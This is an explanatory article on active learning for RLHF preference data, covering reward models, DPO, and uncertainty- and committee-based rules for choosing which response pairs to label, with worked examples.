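# Active learning for preference data: choosing which response pairs to label, and how online feedback differs from batch labelling

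## Preference labels, reward models and the active learning loop

Active learning for preference data is a family of methods for choosing which pairs of language model responses are worth paying someone to compare. Much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant relies on these comparisons. A model trained only to predict text can continue almost any passage, but its answers may be unhelpful or unsafe, and nobody can write a formula for answer quality that a computer could maximise. Developers instead collect judgements of which of two responses is better and train the model on them. When people make the judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

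Each judgement takes time or money, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide which responses to have judged. The developer can collect all the judgements before training, or keep collecting them on the current model's responses and update the model as they come in. The choice of responses and the choice of timing are independent in principle, but many published methods combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for the results.

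### What a preference label is, and why it is costly

A preference label records one judgement comparing two responses to the same prompt, which together are called a *response pair*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the annotator prefers this second answer. The source of the judgement is called the *oracle*. It can be a human annotator, a language model acting as judge, or a simulator, often an existing scoring model that stands in for people during an experiment.

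The label is relative, so a model can learn from a comparison even when both responses are wrong, as Lambert notes in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers like relative verdicts because telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one, but comparing can still be slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared long answers to deliberately hard questions. A plain choice between A and B, which yields a single bit of information, took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes. The annotators also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Comparing short chat replies is presumably faster, but a commercial model needs a great many comparisons. Lambert describes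 a contract of about 500,000 dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones.

A language model is a much cheaper oracle than a human. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 US cents per human label and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label, though the task was spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, which takes less reading than comparing two chat responses. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. How low the noise is depends on the model. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models the same 50 comparisons twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in more than 90% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only about 60%, when chance agreement would be 50%. The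 cheapest labels are therefore not always usable, and specialist material may require either a paid expert or an expensive model. Careful selection is worth most in those cases. When a label costs a tenth of a cent, the computation needed to choose pairs can cost more than the labels it saves.

### From labels to a reward model

To learn from verdicts, developers need an assumption about how verdicts come about. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

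$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731 and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

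A *reward model* is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place one that yields a single number. They then fit it to labelled pairs. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the quantity to minimise is a cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

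The difference between the two predicted rewards is the *reward gap*. If the model predicts a gap of 3 in favour of response A, the loss on that pair is 0.05 when the oracle also prefers A and 3.05 when it prefers B. Training then moves the gap towards the oracle's verdict, with a force proportional to the probability the model gave the opposite verdict. For a gap of 3, this probability is 0.047 when the oracle agrees with the model and 0.953 when it disagrees. For a gap of 0.1, it is close to a half whichever response the oracle prefers.

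The formula treats all annotators as interchangeable, but Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common fix, which the paper also describes, is to multiply the reward difference by a reliability parameter for each annotator, so that a careful annotator's choices follow the rewards closely and a careless one's are closer to random. A single parameter per person is still crude, because someone may judge cooking advice well and code badly.

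### Two routes from labels to a trained policy

The language model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The older route uses the reward model as a substitute judge. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Without a brake the policy would drift towards strange responses that the reward model overrates, having seen nothing like them in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

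$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on this divergence.

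Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$ the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing that sum is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

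$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one, is the *implicit reward* of a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

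The DPO loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with this quantity in place of a separate network's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A policy in DPO training can score unlabelled pairs through its implicit rewards, which is useful for active learning. Take $\beta=0.1$, and suppose training has made response A ten times as probable as it was at the start and response B a tenth as probable. Their implicit rewards are $+0.23$ and $-0.23$, the gap is 0.46, and the predicted chance that the oracle prefers A is 0.61. Before any training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a predicted chance of one half. A selection rule that relies on implicit rewards therefore cannot distinguish between pairs until the policy has been trained on the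 first labels.

### The active learning loop

In ordinary supervised learning, the model trains on all of a dataset that is already labelled, whereas active learning makes collecting labels part of the procedure. Truong, in the Stanford lecture slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, distinguishes two settings. In stream-based active learning, items arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to request a label or skip the item. In pool-based active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled items and can compare them before requesting any labels.

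Muldrew and colleagues adapted the pool-based version to language models. One round of their procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random set of prompts and have the current policy write two responses to each. These response pairs form the pool.
2. Score every pair with an *acquisition function*, a rule that estimates how useful its label would be.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the oracle.
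4. Add the newly labelled pairs to a stored dataset that holds all earlier labels.
5. Reset the policy to its starting weights and train it with DPO on the whole stored dataset.
6. Go back to the beginning with the retrained policy, unless the labelling budget is gone.

With a budget of 1,000 labels and 100 labels a round, the loop runs ten times. Resetting the weights means each round repeats the training of earlier rounds, which Muldrew and colleagues accept because they assume labels cost more than retraining. Resetting also makes it easier to compare selection rules. Every version of the final model starts from the same weights and trains on the same number of labels, so a difference in quality comes from the pairs that the rule chose, either directly or through the responses that the retrained policy then wrote. A design that updates the policy immediately with each new set of labels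 makes that comparison harder to interpret.

Methods differ in their acquisition function. Some favour pairs whose two responses seem about equally likely to be preferred, some favour pairs on which several reward models disagree, and some favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

Every scoring rule has to beat random selection, which runs the same loop with the same number of labels but picks the pairs at random. Random selection requires no scoring, and it keeps the stored dataset representative of the prompts and responses in the pool, whereas a scoring rule skews the dataset towards the pairs that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists representativeness as a consideration alongside uncertainty. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on simulated robots and video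 games, choosing comparisons by the disagreement among several reward predictors led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks.

### When the item to label is a response pair

In a standard application of active learning, such as sorting medical images, the pool of unlabelled examples exists before learning begins. With preference data, the policy has to generate the response pairs. If the selection rule uses the responses, the policy must generate them before they can be scored, and the oracle may never label most of them.

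Sampling more responses per prompt gives the acquisition function more pairs to choose from, since $n$ responses form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a method for training on continuously collected labels, samples 20 responses per prompt, which makes 190 possible pairs. A reward model needs to score each response only once, because the gap for any pair is the difference between its two scores.

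Those 190 pairs hold far less than 190 separate pieces of information. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The comparisons from one ranking were so strongly correlated that when the researchers shuffled them into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. To fix this, they treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training item. An acquisition function that scores pairs one by one can run into the same problem, because its highest-scoring pairs may be near-duplicates.

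The pool of response pairs also has to change, because the policy writes different responses after it learns from a round of labels. Older pairs may show faults it no longer has. Lambert reports that developers work on the assumption that the best preference data come from the current family of models, but adds that the need for such data is not well documented. Under that assumption, the loop has to generate a new pool every round.

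Developers can also select prompts and annotators. Ranking prompts before generating any response pairs saves generation as well as labelling. Singhal and colleagues pay for labels only on prompts where their reward models disagree about the best response, and let the reward models label pairs for the other prompts. Liu and colleagues also choose the annotator, since a chemist's label on a hard chemistry question is more valuable than a non-specialist's.

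### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more labels can remove it. Suppose a prompt asks for a short program in a language that is absent from the stored dataset, and one response works while the other does not run. Nearly every competent annotator would pick the working program, but a reward model trained without any examples of the language may predict only a 0.5 probability that it is preferred. Labels on similar pairs should move that prediction towards 1.

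*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels, and more labels do not remove it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption that the true preference probability is the share of a population that prefers one response, and that a single annotator's label is a random draw from that population. Suppose the prompt asks for a poem about autumn, only one of the two responses rhymes, and half of all annotators prefer it. A thousand labels would establish quite precisely that the share is one half, but the next label would be as unpredictable as the first.

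Labellers often disagree about which response is better. Those who supplied the training data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair, that split would be about 84 to 16. In practice, some pairs are surely near-unanimous and others close to even. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also reports significant disagreement between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Part of the disagreement is carelessness and part is taste, and a reward model trained on one label per pair cannot separate them.

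A single reward model can give 0.5 for both the program and the poem, although a label would be useful for the program and nearly useless for the poem. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the main aim of active learning as quickly reducing epistemic uncertainty, which researchers usually represent with a Bayesian model or an ensemble of several models trained for the same task. The members of an ensemble should agree where the labels settle a question, and may differ where the labels leave it open. Their agreement can be misleading, however, because models with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistakes.

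### Three pairs and three reward models

To compare the selection rules, we can imagine a developer with three unlabelled response pairs, three reward models and enough money for one label. For each pair, each reward model predicts a gap, the reward of response A minus the reward of response B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a probability that the oracle will prefer A.

| Pair | Reward gaps from the three models | Probability that the oracle prefers A |
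|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.525, 0.525, 0.525 |
| 2 | −2, +1, +2 | 0.119, 0.731, 0.881 |
| 3 | +3, +3, +3 | 0.953, 0.953, 0.953 |

For pair 1, all three models give each response about a 50% chance of being preferred. The pair might be the two poems, on which people are divided, or the two programs, which are in a language none of the models has learned.

On pair 2, one model gives B an 88% chance and the other two favour A. The three probabilities average 0.577, close to the 0.525 for pair 1, so a developer who looked only at averages would think the two pairs were much alike.

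In pair 3, A is the clear favourite. If the models are right, the oracle will choose A about 95% of the time, and the label will confirm their prediction. If the oracle chooses B, all three models will have a large loss and receive a large correction. There is a case for labelling each of these pairs, and the acquisition functions in use differ in which one they select.

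## Selecting the pairs whose outcome is least certain

One of the oldest acquisition functions selects the items whose labels the current model predicts with the least confidence. Lewis and Gale (1994) called it uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort news headlines into categories that each covered between 7 and 49 of every 10,000 headlines. A random sample of a few hundred headlines may contain no member of such a category, in which case a classifier cannot learn the category from it. Lewis and Gale first trained a classifier on three known members. They then looked up the labels of four headlines whose predicted probability of membership was close to 0.5, retrained on everything labelled so far, and repeated the cycle 249 times. In the best case, uncertainty sampling matched random sampling with one five-hundredth of the labels.

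Savings on that scale are unlikely with preference data. Much of the gain probably came from finding members of a rare class, and preference data have no rare class, because swapping the two responses turns a verdict for A into a verdict for B. Lewis and Gale acknowledge that a single model tends to underestimate its own uncertainty, and this weakness also applies to preference data.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

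Researchers commonly score uncertainty in three ways. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the oracle prefers response A, so that B has probability $1-p$. The scores are

$$\text{least confidence}=1-\max(p,\,1-p),\qquad \text{margin}=|p-(1-p)|,$$

$$\text{entropy}=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Least confidence is the model's estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong. The margin is the probability of the likelier verdict minus the probability of the other, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy is the average information in the verdict, measured in bits, and reaches its maximum of one bit when both verdicts are equally likely.

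With two possible verdicts, all three measures depend only on the distance $d=|p-\tfrac12|$. Least confidence equals $\tfrac12-d$, the margin equals $2d$, and entropy falls as $d$ grows, so all three rank a pool of pairs in the same order of uncertainty. The choice between them matters only if the oracle has a third option, such as declaring a tie. Suppose the predicted probabilities for A, B and a tie are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on one pair, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on another. The margin rule selects the first pair, because its two likeliest verdicts are equally probable, while least confidence and entropy select the second.

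Under the Bradley–Terry model, $d$ depends only on the size of the reward gap $\Delta$:

$$\big|\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\big|=\tfrac12\tanh\!\big(|\Delta|/2\big).$$

The right-hand side increases with $|\Delta|$, so least-confidence selection picks the response pairs with the smallest absolute reward gap. With DPO, the gap is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards.

For the three pairs in the earlier example, averaging the three models' probabilities gives these scores:

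| Pair | Average probability for A | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.423 | 0.154 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 0.275 |

All three rules select pair 1, whether they use the average of the three models or any one model alone. Pair 2 is a close second on the averages.

### The entropy of the policy is a different quantity

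The word entropy also appears in this literature for a property of the policy. The predictive entropy of a prompt measures how varied the policy's responses to it are:

$$\mathcal H(x)=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\;\approx\;-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi\big(y^{(n)}\mid x\big).$$

The exact value would require a sum over every possible response. The approximation on the right is a Monte Carlo estimate that adds up the token log probabilities in each of $N$ sampled responses and averages the totals. Muldrew and colleagues used eight samples per prompt.

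This entropy estimate is a poor guide to how uncertain the oracle's preference is. A prompt for a short story has high entropy because the policy can write many different stories, but nearly every annotator will prefer a complete story to one that breaks off in mid-sentence. A prompt for the capital of France has low entropy, yet annotators may have little preference between the two sampled answers if they are "Paris" and "It is Paris". The estimate also tends to be higher for longer responses, since every token adds to the sum.

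Muldrew and colleagues note that predictive entropy alone does not capture how well the model reflects the oracle's preferences, and in their experiments selecting prompts by entropy showed no clear benefit over random selection. They trained one small model to complete film reviews and another to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the oracle and nine repetitions of each run. On the reviews, entropy selection gave a win rate against the starting model of 74% after 256 labels and 89% after 768, compared with 76% and 88% for random selection. On the summaries, the win rates against human-written ones after 512 labels were 58% for entropy and 56% for random selection. The standard errors were about one percentage point or less.

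### An experimental design built on small gaps

One argument for labelling near-ties is that their verdicts are hard to predict, so each label provides more information. If the model's probabilities are right, the verdict on pair 1 provides almost a full bit on average, compared with about a quarter of a bit for pair 3. The predicted probability also changes fastest with the reward gap when the gap is near zero, so a label there is more informative about the gap, as measured by the Fisher information. Finally, close pairs are the ones a reward model is most likely to put in the wrong order.

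Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn this intuition into a method with a guarantee. They represent each response pair by a fixed feature vector $z$ and assume that its true reward gap is $z^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector. The goal is to identify the better response in every pair in the pool, with high probability and as few labels as possible. This requires learning only the sign of each gap.

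After some labels, the learner has an estimate of each gap and a confidence interval around it. Many earlier methods try to narrow the widest intervals or reduce uncertainty about $\theta^*$ as a whole. Zhao and Jun point out that a wide interval may not need narrowing. If the estimated gap is 3 and the interval runs from 1 to 5, the whole interval is positive, so the sign is already settled. If the estimate is 0.2 and the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, the interval is much narrower but includes zero, so the sign is still uncertain.

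Their objective is to distribute the labels over the pool, with a share $\lambda_z$ for each pair, so as to solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\lVert z\rVert_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}.$$

The matrix $H$ summarises the information that the labels provide about $\theta^*$, and the numerator is proportional to the width of the confidence interval for pair $z$. Dividing by the true gap gives more weight to close pairs, which need narrower intervals. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so, all else equal, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs about a hundred times as many labels as a pair with a gap of 1. Labels on other pairs with similar features also narrow the interval.

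$\theta^*$ is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it as it goes. A warm-up phase provides a first estimate. In each later round, the algorithm recomputes the distribution of labels, collects new ones, drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, then halves the threshold. When no pairs are left, it collects fresh labels on the pairs selected in those rounds and fits the final model to the fresh labels alone. This step is needed because the confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit. It roughly doubles the number of labels the main phase needs.

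Zhao and Jun prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a chosen error level $\delta$, the final model orders every pair correctly. The leading term in their bound on the number of labels is the square of the minimum above, times logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound for any strategy with the same guarantee. The squared minimum is larger than the matching quantity in the lower bound by at most a constant factor. This factor depends on the largest true gap in the pool, and is about 2.8 for a gap of 3 and about 19 for a gap of 5. The comparison leaves out the logarithmic factors and the labels used in the warm-up.

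A simpler greedy version scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. In the numerical example above, the first pair scores $2-3=-1$ and the second $0.5-0.2=0.3$, so the second gets the label. This rule can require far fewer labels than one based on width alone. Suppose there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, one with a gap of 0.1 and the rest with gaps of 1. A rule based on width spreads labels almost evenly here, which takes a number of labels proportional to $100/0.1^2=10{,}000$. The greedy rule takes a number proportional to $100+1/0.1^2=200$, because it stops labelling each easy pair once the sign of its gap is clear.

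Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training only a linear reward function on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Plain least-confidence selection was less accurate early on but comparable by the end. In a second test, they used each trained reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then evaluated the picks with two larger reward models. The results favoured the greedy rule over all five alternatives, although some confidence intervals included zero.

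In a test by Zhao and Jun on artificial data, least-confidence selection did significantly worse than every other method, including random selection. The pool had 60 pairs with wide gaps and 40 with narrow ones, and the features of the narrow pairs differed from one another along very few directions. Methods were scored by the number of pairs whose estimated gap was larger than its estimated uncertainty, after about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. Least-confidence selection concentrated on the narrow pairs, which were nearly redundant, so its labels gave little information about the directions that mattered for the other pairs. The pool was designed to be difficult, and the scoring favours methods built around confidence intervals, but real pools also contain clusters of similar close pairs, such as several paraphrases of one answer. These results support combining a small gap with a measure of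 what the model has yet to learn more strongly than they support using a small gap alone.

None of these experiments trained a policy, and Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it. Under their objective, misordering a near-tie is no less serious than misordering a pair with a wide gap, but a policy that picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses loses very little.

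### Small implicit reward gaps in DPO training

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, did train policies and applied the plain rule. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples from a public preference dataset, including a first round of DPO, so the implicit rewards were already informative when selection began. The policy then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which makes 28 possible pairs per prompt. A fixed reward model, PairRM, served as the oracle.

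The rule can be used to choose which of a prompt's 28 pairs to label or, when each prompt has one pair, which prompts to keep. For each choice, Yang and colleagues compared the smallest implicit reward gaps, the largest gaps and a random selection, while making the other choice at random. They measured win rates against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, with both PairRM and GPT-4 as judges.

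Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps produced the best policies at both levels, followed by random selection and then the largest gaps. When the researchers selected across prompts and raised the number of labelled pairs from 15,000 to all 20,000, the policy trained on the smallest gaps got markedly worse, because the 5,000 added pairs were those with the largest gaps. The policy trained on the largest gaps improved when the pairs with the smallest gaps were added. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on pairs the model is already confident about leads to overfitting.

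They also checked how often the implicit rewards agreed with the oracle. On the pairs with the smallest gaps, agreement was 55% for selection within prompts and 54% for selection across them, barely above chance. On the pairs with the largest gaps, it was 63% and 61%. Even a large implicit gap predicted the oracle's preference poorly, and a small one often meant that the policy had not learned that preference. PairRM may have scored one response clearly higher in many of the small-gap pairs.

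The advantage lasted through three rounds of selection and training. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to each of 10,000 new prompts. The rule selected the closest pair for each prompt and then kept the closest half of those pairs, which left 5,000 to label. The policy improved in every round with this rule, but with random selection it improved only in the first round or two and then declined. Using more of the labelling budget in early rounds gave a win rate of 13.5% with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 13.1% for an even split and 12.1% for a budget that grew over time. With PairRM as the judge, the even split was slightly ahead. These differences are small, so only the case against saving labels for later rounds has much support.

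Muldrew and colleagues used a freshly initialised policy and far fewer labels, and they reached the opposite conclusion about wide gaps. The ranking Yang and colleagues found may therefore depend on the stage of training.

### When the tie is real

PairRM was a convenient oracle for this rule because its labels on near-ties contained no random noise. A fixed reward model produces the same label every time it compares the same two responses in the same order, however close they are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated oracle may have biased their findings. They also treated every label as requiring equal effort, although people may take longer on close comparisons.

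The plain rule works poorly with a noisy oracle. If the true reward gap of a pair is 0.1, the oracle prefers the better response only 52.5% of the time. A developer would need about 1,500 independent labels to identify the better response by majority vote at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 14 for a gap of 1. If the gap is exactly zero, as it might be for the two autumn poems, no number of labels can identify a better response, yet the rule keeps giving the highest priority to that pair, or to similar pairs in the next pool. When the gap is zero or close to it, the reward model is largely fitting noise.

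Zhao and Jun's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that no pair in the pool is an exact tie. Their greedy rule handles ties better than the plain rule at first, because labelling a tied pair narrows its interval and lowers its score until other unresolved pairs score higher. But the tied pair's score never becomes clearly negative, and once the other pairs are settled, the rule uses the rest of the labelling budget on ties.

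Human annotators seem less reliable on close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. The test covered only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers considered the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use when testing their models.

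*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that agreement between annotators depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two texts. It puts agreement at about 65% for the hardest comparisons of summaries, where chance would be 50%. Both summaries in those comparisons came from the same policy, sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes the output more varied). An active learning loop that draws both responses from the current policy produces pairs of the same kind. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows theoretically that, under fairly general assumptions, two responses to one prompt differ less in reward, on average, than responses to two different prompts, which makes the labels less accurate. The pool is therefore already weighted towards close pairs before the smallest-gap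 rule selects the closest.

Indecision may also show in how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, while those who reread the text agreed more often. The study did not measure the difference in quality between the responses. Muldrew and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 repeated their verdicts, but did not separate close pairs from clear ones, so their test cannot show whether model judges are also less consistent on close pairs.

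The harm from the noise should depend on how well the model can already predict the oracle. Early in training, a small predicted gap often means that the model has not yet learned which response is better, as the 54–55% agreement in the DPO experiment suggests, and many of the selected pairs will have a clear winner. As the predictions improve, the smallest predicted gaps should increasingly belong to real ties, and the labels will be less useful. A single predicted probability cannot distinguish these two cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs to estimate how much the label would reveal about the reward model itself, a quantity known as mutual information.

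## Selecting the pairs on which reward models disagree

Several reward models trained on the same labels can provide this estimate. If some confidently predict A and others confidently predict B, some must be wrong, and the label is evidence about which ones. Acquisition functions that use *committee disagreement* select the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

### Query by committee

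In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) explain the idea with a guessing game. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1. The learner names a number, and the oracle replies that the hidden one is higher or lower. The values that fit all the replies so far form the *version space*, which in this game is a shrinking interval. As it shrinks, random guesses fall outside it more often and provide no information. After 20 random guesses, the interval still covers about 9% of the range on average. A learner who always names the interval's midpoint gains exactly one bit per guess, and after 20 guesses the interval covers about a millionth of the range.

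For a neural network, the version space is the set of all weights that fit the labels so far. Nobody can calculate which input would cut that set in half, so Seung and colleagues approximated the cut. They drew a committee of an even number of models at random from the version space and requested a label for an input that half of the committee classified as positive and half as negative. A larger committee brings the cut closer to an exact halving. For a very simple network, Seung and colleagues calculated that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, whereas it falls much more slowly with random inputs. Freund, Seung and colleagues proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992) that a committee of two is enough for an exponential fall, provided the information gained per label stays above some positive level.

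The theory in *Query by Committee* assumes that labels contain no noise and that some setting of the weights reproduces the oracle exactly. With preference labels, one careless label could exclude the best weights from the version space. Finding a disagreement also takes longer as the models improve, because halving the error roughly doubles the number of candidates the committee has to check.

Counting votes also ignores how confident the models are. In the three-pair example, the models split two to one on pair 2, where their predicted gaps are −2, +1 and +2. They would also split two to one if the gaps were −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, even though all three would then predict a near-tie.

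### Measuring disagreement in bits

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, replaced the vote with a measure of information. A Bayesian learner has a probability distribution over possible models, and the most useful label is the one expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution the most. Calculating the reduction directly would require updating the distribution for every candidate pair and each possible label. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so Houlsby and colleagues instead calculated how much knowing the model would reduce uncertainty about the label. This requires only the entropy of a label, which is easy to calculate.

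Suppose a committee of $K$ reward models represents the distribution, and member $k$ gives response A a probability $p_k$ of being preferred. With $H$ for the entropy of a verdict, the score is

$$I=H\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

This is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The score is high when the committee as a whole is uncertain but its members are individually confident. For the three pairs, the calculation gives these values:

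| Pair | Entropy of mean prediction (bits) | Mean entropy of members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.631 | 0.351 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |

(The mutual information for pair 2 comes from unrounded entropies.)

The committee selects pair 2, whereas least-confidence selection would select pair 1. Skipping pair 1 is right if it consists of the two autumn poems, but a mistake if it consists of the two programs. None of the three models has learned to compare the programs, and they all make the same prediction, so the score is zero. BALD can detect a gap in what the models have learned only if the gap makes their predictions differ.

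Many studies of preference data use the variance of the members' probabilities instead of mutual information. For pair 2, the total variance of the verdict is 0.244. Differences between the members account for 0.109 of this, and the randomness that each member predicts accounts for the rest. The two scores usually rank pairs similarly, but they differ when the members favour the same response. Suppose two members give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for one pair and 0.90 and 0.99 for another. The first pair has slightly more variance, but the second has over four times as much mutual information.

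Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other rules, including random selection and vote counting. One of their artificial datasets had a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, much like a cluster of tied response pairs. Entropy selection and vote counting both did poorly on it because neither separates noise in the labels from uncertainty about the model. BALD was the best or nearly the best rule on every dataset, including three preference datasets. It sometimes did badly on the first few labels, so Houlsby and colleagues recommend choosing those at random.

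Their model was a Gaussian process, which keeps an explicit distribution over functions and suits small datasets. A language model has no such distribution, so developers have to approximate one.

### Building a committee from language models

The direct approach is to fine-tune several complete reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned all the weights. They trained each copy on its own random selection of about half the labelled pairs, a technique called bootstrapping. Ten models need ten times the training compute and storage of one, and scoring 100 responses with them takes 1,000 passes through a full-size network.

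A committee of reward models needs less compute if its members share most of their network. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran each response once through Gemini Nano, a small Google language model whose weights they kept frozen. They passed the resulting embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, to ten separate heads, each a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The committee needs little more compute than a single reward model because the pass through the language model uses by far the most. But every head receives the same embedding, so if a working program and a broken one have nearly the same embedding, no head can learn to tell them apart.

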